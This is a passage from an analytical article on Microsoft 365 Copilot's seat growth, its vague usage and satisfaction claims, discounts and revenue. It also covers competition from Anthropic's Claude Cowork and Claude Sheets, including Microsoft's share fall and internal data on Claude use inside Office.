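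| Volkswagen | Over 330,000 | Has announced plans | October |
| KPMG | Over 276,000 | Expanding to its whole workforce | July |
| HSBC | 200,000 | Has committed to the seats | July |

These figures describe different stages of a purchase, so they can't simply be added to the seat count. Even if July's total included all of them except Volkswagen's, the five customers would make up only about 7% of it. Another ten companies, including Boeing, Procter & Gamble and Wells Fargo, had each bought at least 60,000 seats.

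Accenture, EY and KPMG are consulting firms, and July's list also included the IT services companies Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services and Wipro. Firms like these earn money by helping other businesses install and use Microsoft's software, which gives them a reason to adopt Copilot that a hospital or carmaker doesn't have. Their orders are therefore weaker evidence that Copilot pays for itself.

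Nadella said NHS England chose Copilot after a trial in which the tool saved employees an average of 43 minutes a day, more than twice the Department for Work and Pensions' estimate of 19. The NHS still has to turn small time savings for half a million employees into shorter waiting lists or lower spending.

By late July hundreds of large customers had bought "millions of seats" of E7, which includes Copilot. EY placed the largest order. In October Microsoft said thousands of customers had bought the bundle, but still gave the number of seats only as "millions".

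In their prepared remarks in July, Nadella and Hood didn't explain how E7 seats relate to the 30 million. If each one counts as a Copilot seat, the bundle could account for a large part of the 10 million added that quarter. But a customer that already paid for Copilot and moved the same employees to E7 would add nothing to the total.

### Microsoft's usage claims

In July Nadella said that average weekly engagement with Copilot was "on par with Outlook and Teams". In April he had compared it only with Outlook. He did not define engagement, so it is unclear whether people with a paid seat used Copilot as much as their email.

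Suppose a company has 1,000 Copilot seats, and in one week 400 employees use Copilot and 950 use Outlook, each group on an average of four days. Engagement per active user is then four days for both products, but engagement per seat is 1.6 days for Copilot and 3.8 for Outlook. Nadella also didn't say whether Microsoft was counting days, minutes or requests. An employee who asks Copilot to summarize a message in Outlook is using both products, which makes the comparison even harder.

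UC Today points out that outsiders could not check the claim, because Nadella gave no number and Microsoft had changed the measures it used over the year. (The article dates the figure of 15 million seats to April, but Microsoft reported it in January.)

The other claims have similar gaps:

| Claim in July | What Microsoft left open |
|---|---|
| User satisfaction doubled over three quarters | The scale, the starting score and who answered |
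| Conversations per user nearly doubled in a year | The number of conversations, and whether "users" includes everyone with a seat |
| Customers reach "high usage" within days instead of months | How many customers ever reach it |
| Customers giving Copilot to most of their information workers rose nearly 75% in a quarter | The number of such customers |

Microsoft defined "high usage" as more than 80% of a customer's users being active in a month. But Gartner's Dan Wilson had already criticized this kind of monthly count as too lenient.

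In October, Nadella said that satisfaction with Copilot, which had earlier doubled, had improved by nearly another 20%. Together, these gains put the score at almost 2.4 times its autumn 2025 level. If the scale runs from 0 to 100, the score cannot have started above about 42. If it is a net score, like the one Recon Analytics used for accuracy, it could have started close to zero, where even a small improvement can double it. In both cases, Microsoft's users were not very satisfied with Copilot when Gemini 3 and Claude Cowork came out.

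Nadella also said in October that daily users had risen nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. He was describing the new app for both consumers and businesses, and did not say which of them he was counting. The growth is probably real, but it doesn't show how many paid seats people use.

### Why sales grew

Copilot had improved by the time sales accelerated. Microsoft made Agent Mode the default in Word, Excel and PowerPoint in late April, and cut Copilot's response times by 25% between April and June. Better answers would make it easier for an employer that had tested Copilot with a few hundred people to buy it for all its employees.

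Copilot Cowork is a less likely cause of the growth up to July, because it went on general sale only two weeks before the quarter ended and organizations rarely decide to buy 200,000 seats that quickly. Some may have bought seats because they expected to use agents later. The NHS had held a trial first, so it probably based its decision mainly on what Copilot could do before Cowork's release.

The jump may be partly seasonal, because April to June is the last quarter of Microsoft's fiscal year, when salespeople have annual targets to meet and customers often sign large contracts. Salespeople could also offer the new E7 bundle to customers who were renewing E5. An October seat count would have shown whether additions stayed high after the year-end rush.

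Microsoft was also pushing Copilot harder. In April Hood listed higher spending on Copilot advertising among the reasons for rising costs. In October she reported "weaker sales execution" for E3, the cheaper Microsoft 365 plan, and for products sold on their own. She said Microsoft was still working out how to balance these traditional sales with E7, Copilot and usage-based products. The sales force seems to have concentrated on the new products at the expense of the old ones. Hood also blamed the weaker execution for some of the slowdown in business seats, whose growth fell from 6% to 5%. Growth would also be expected to slow if customers were starting to need fewer office workers, but a change of one percentage point is too small to tell the two explanations apart.

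Discounts probably helped too. At $30 a month, 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year. If every customer got the 20% to 40% discounts that Directions on Microsoft had reported, the total would be $6.5 billion to $8.6 billion.

Microsoft's revenue fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. At list price, the 15 million seats added between January and July would earn $1.35 billion a quarter, or about 6% of what Microsoft 365's business cloud earned in late 2025. That should speed up growth somewhat. Yet Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results show this revenue growing 17% in the July to September quarter, or 18% after adjusting for an unusual benefit the year before. It had also grown 17% in the last quarter of 2025.

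Discounts, new customers who had not yet started paying for all their seats, or weak sales of E3 could explain why growth barely changed. GitHub Copilot also raised the October figure, and Hood said its strong sales were the reason revenue had beaten expectations. The number of seats, even after doubling, is therefore a poor guide to how much money Microsoft 365 Copilot was making.

### Claude Sheets and the fall in Microsoft's shares

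Claude Cowork saved its work as files for Microsoft's programs. On 10 November Anthropic gave users tools to continue the work in Claude. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Sheets, Whiteboards, and Interactive Connectors* (2026) describes them.

| Tool | What it does | Availability | Closest Microsoft product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sheets | Colleagues and Claude build spreadsheets together, with formulas and several tabs | Test version | Excel |
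| Claude Whiteboards | A team arranges ideas on a shared board and Claude summarizes them | Test version | Whiteboard |
| Claude Data | Makes dashboards and reports from a company's databases | General release | Power BI |
| Claude Meetings | Joins calls and takes notes | Announced for later | Copilot in Teams |

The first three came with all paid Claude plans at no extra charge. Anthropic also let other software companies, including Adobe and Atlassian, put working versions of their programs inside Claude.

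According to International Business Times' *Microsoft Stock Fell After Anthropic Launches Claude Sheets to Rival Excel* (2026), teams used to move Claude's first draft to another program, where Claude could not see their changes. With Sheets, an accountant can ask for a budget, two colleagues can correct it, and Claude can update the forecast using their corrections. If they do all of this in Claude, Microsoft loses Excel usage as well as a possible Copilot sale. Before Sheets launched, the Copilot add-on was more exposed to competition than Excel.

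But Sheets was not ready to replace Excel. Nicholas Lin, the Anthropic product head responsible, described it as fairly basic and said it wasn't meant for complex work such as financial modelling, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic将发布办公套件整合AI功能 对抗微软、谷歌* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report. He recommended Anthropic's add-in for existing spreadsheet programs for that work, and said Microsoft's and Google's products still had their place, especially in more advanced business uses. Lin had reason to promote Sheets, so his modesty is convincing. Users can also export their work to Excel, according to 虎嗅网's *Claude上线白板和表格，把打工人当甲方伺候* (2026), which makes it easier to try Sheets and to leave it.

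Microsoft's shares fell more than 3% during the day and closed 2.2% lower. This was a smaller drop than the 2.9% on 3 February, after the Cowork plugins, or the 10% after the January results. It came soon after the announcement, so the new tools probably caused much of it. Alphabet, which makes Google Sheets, lost only 0.27%, perhaps because office software is a much smaller part of its business.

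Investors also had reason to watch Anthropic closely that day because it was about to list its shares. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Unveils Office Tools Ahead of IPO, Taking on Microsoft* (2026) reported that the company was trying to win more business users beyond programmers. A company in that position benefits from showing that it can enter Microsoft's largest markets, even with an unfinished product.

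### Microsoft's data on Claude inside Office

The following week, Holmes reported in *Microsoft Data Shows Claude Is Stalling Against Copilot in Office* on internal Microsoft data that made Anthropic look less threatening. The data covered the features that let people use Claude inside Microsoft's programs for tasks such as sorting email. Seyfferth (2026) reports in *Microsoft-Daten* that Claude was failing to match Copilot in Word, Excel and Outlook.

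This comparison is useful because an employee working in Excel can open either Anthropic's add-in or Copilot, and Microsoft is well placed to count how often people do each. If Claude's use was stalling there, many people who wanted help with an open document were content with Copilot or found it more convenient. Copilot has an advantage because Microsoft builds it into the programs, while the Claude add-in requires a Claude plan or a company account with a cloud provider, but that advantage is also a strength of the product.

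The data can't measure how much office work people do with Claude outside Microsoft's apps. For example, an analyst might ask Claude Cowork to combine 30 sales reports into a spreadsheet, then spend five minutes checking the totals in Excel. Microsoft can record five minutes of Excel use and no use of the Claude add-in, although Claude did nearly all the work. If the analyst uses Claude Sheets instead of Excel, Microsoft may record nothing.

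Such a shift could even make Claude look weaker, because someone who used the add-in every day in October and moved to Claude Sheets in November would appear in Microsoft's data as a lost Claude user. Claude Sheets launched only days before Holmes's article came out, so this can't explain much of the stalling he reported, but it will make later figures harder to interpret.

Claude and Copilot also overlap. Anthropic's *Advancing Claude for Excel and PowerPoint* states that Claude powers Agent Mode in Excel for Copilot customers, and Copilot Cowork initially ran only on Claude. When Copilot sends an employee's task to Claude, Microsoft has won the user but still needs Anthropic's model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic gives Claude shared context across Microsoft Excel and PowerPoint* reports that companies can run Anthropic's add-ins through Microsoft's own cloud, so Microsoft can also earn money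 when employees choose Claude.

Microsoft has an obvious interest in this data becoming public days after its shares fell. That is no reason to think the numbers are wrong, but they cover only work that stayed in Office, so they don't show how much work is leaving it, which was what investors had worried about.

### How Copilot and Anthropic could both grow

Anthropic's annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, reached $81 billion at the end of October, according to 凤凰网科技. It had risen by $10 billion in a month, nearly as much as all of Copilot's seats would bring in over a year at list price.

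The comparison exaggerates the competition between Microsoft and Anthropic, because Anthropic's figure covers everything it sells, and programmers had driven much of the demand for its tools. If a firm with 1,000 employees increases its Copilot seats from 33 to 65, in line with the average paid share, Microsoft earns another $11,520 a year at list price. If 20 of the firm's programmers each use $300 worth of Claude a month, Anthropic earns $72,000 a year. Both companies can report rapid growth without taking customers from each other.

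Microsoft was paying for Claude while it sold Copilot. The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude* calls Microsoft one of Anthropic's biggest corporate customers. Kanchwala, in *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool*, reports that Microsoft had planned to spend $1 billion a year on Anthropic's technology and then cut this by a third. The original plan shows that a company with Copilot can still want Claude, but the cut shows that companies may not keep paying for both once managers look at the bill. Few other companies, however, can replace Claude with tools of their own. Kanchwala adds that Anthropic still led in adoption among US businesses.

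About 430 million Microsoft 365 business seats still lacked the paid Copilot, so both Copilot and Claude Cowork had plenty of room to sell to office workers. Copilot's seat count could therefore rise even while it lost sales to Claude. If an employer bought 2,000 Copilot seats instead of 5,000 because some departments preferred Cowork, those 2,000 seats would still count as growth in Microsoft's results.

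As a shareholder, Microsoft also gains from Anthropic's success. In the April to June quarter, it recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic, more than the $2.7 billion that 30 million Copilot seats would bring in per quarter at list price. However, the gain reflects a higher valuation, which could fall again, while customers pay for their seats every month.
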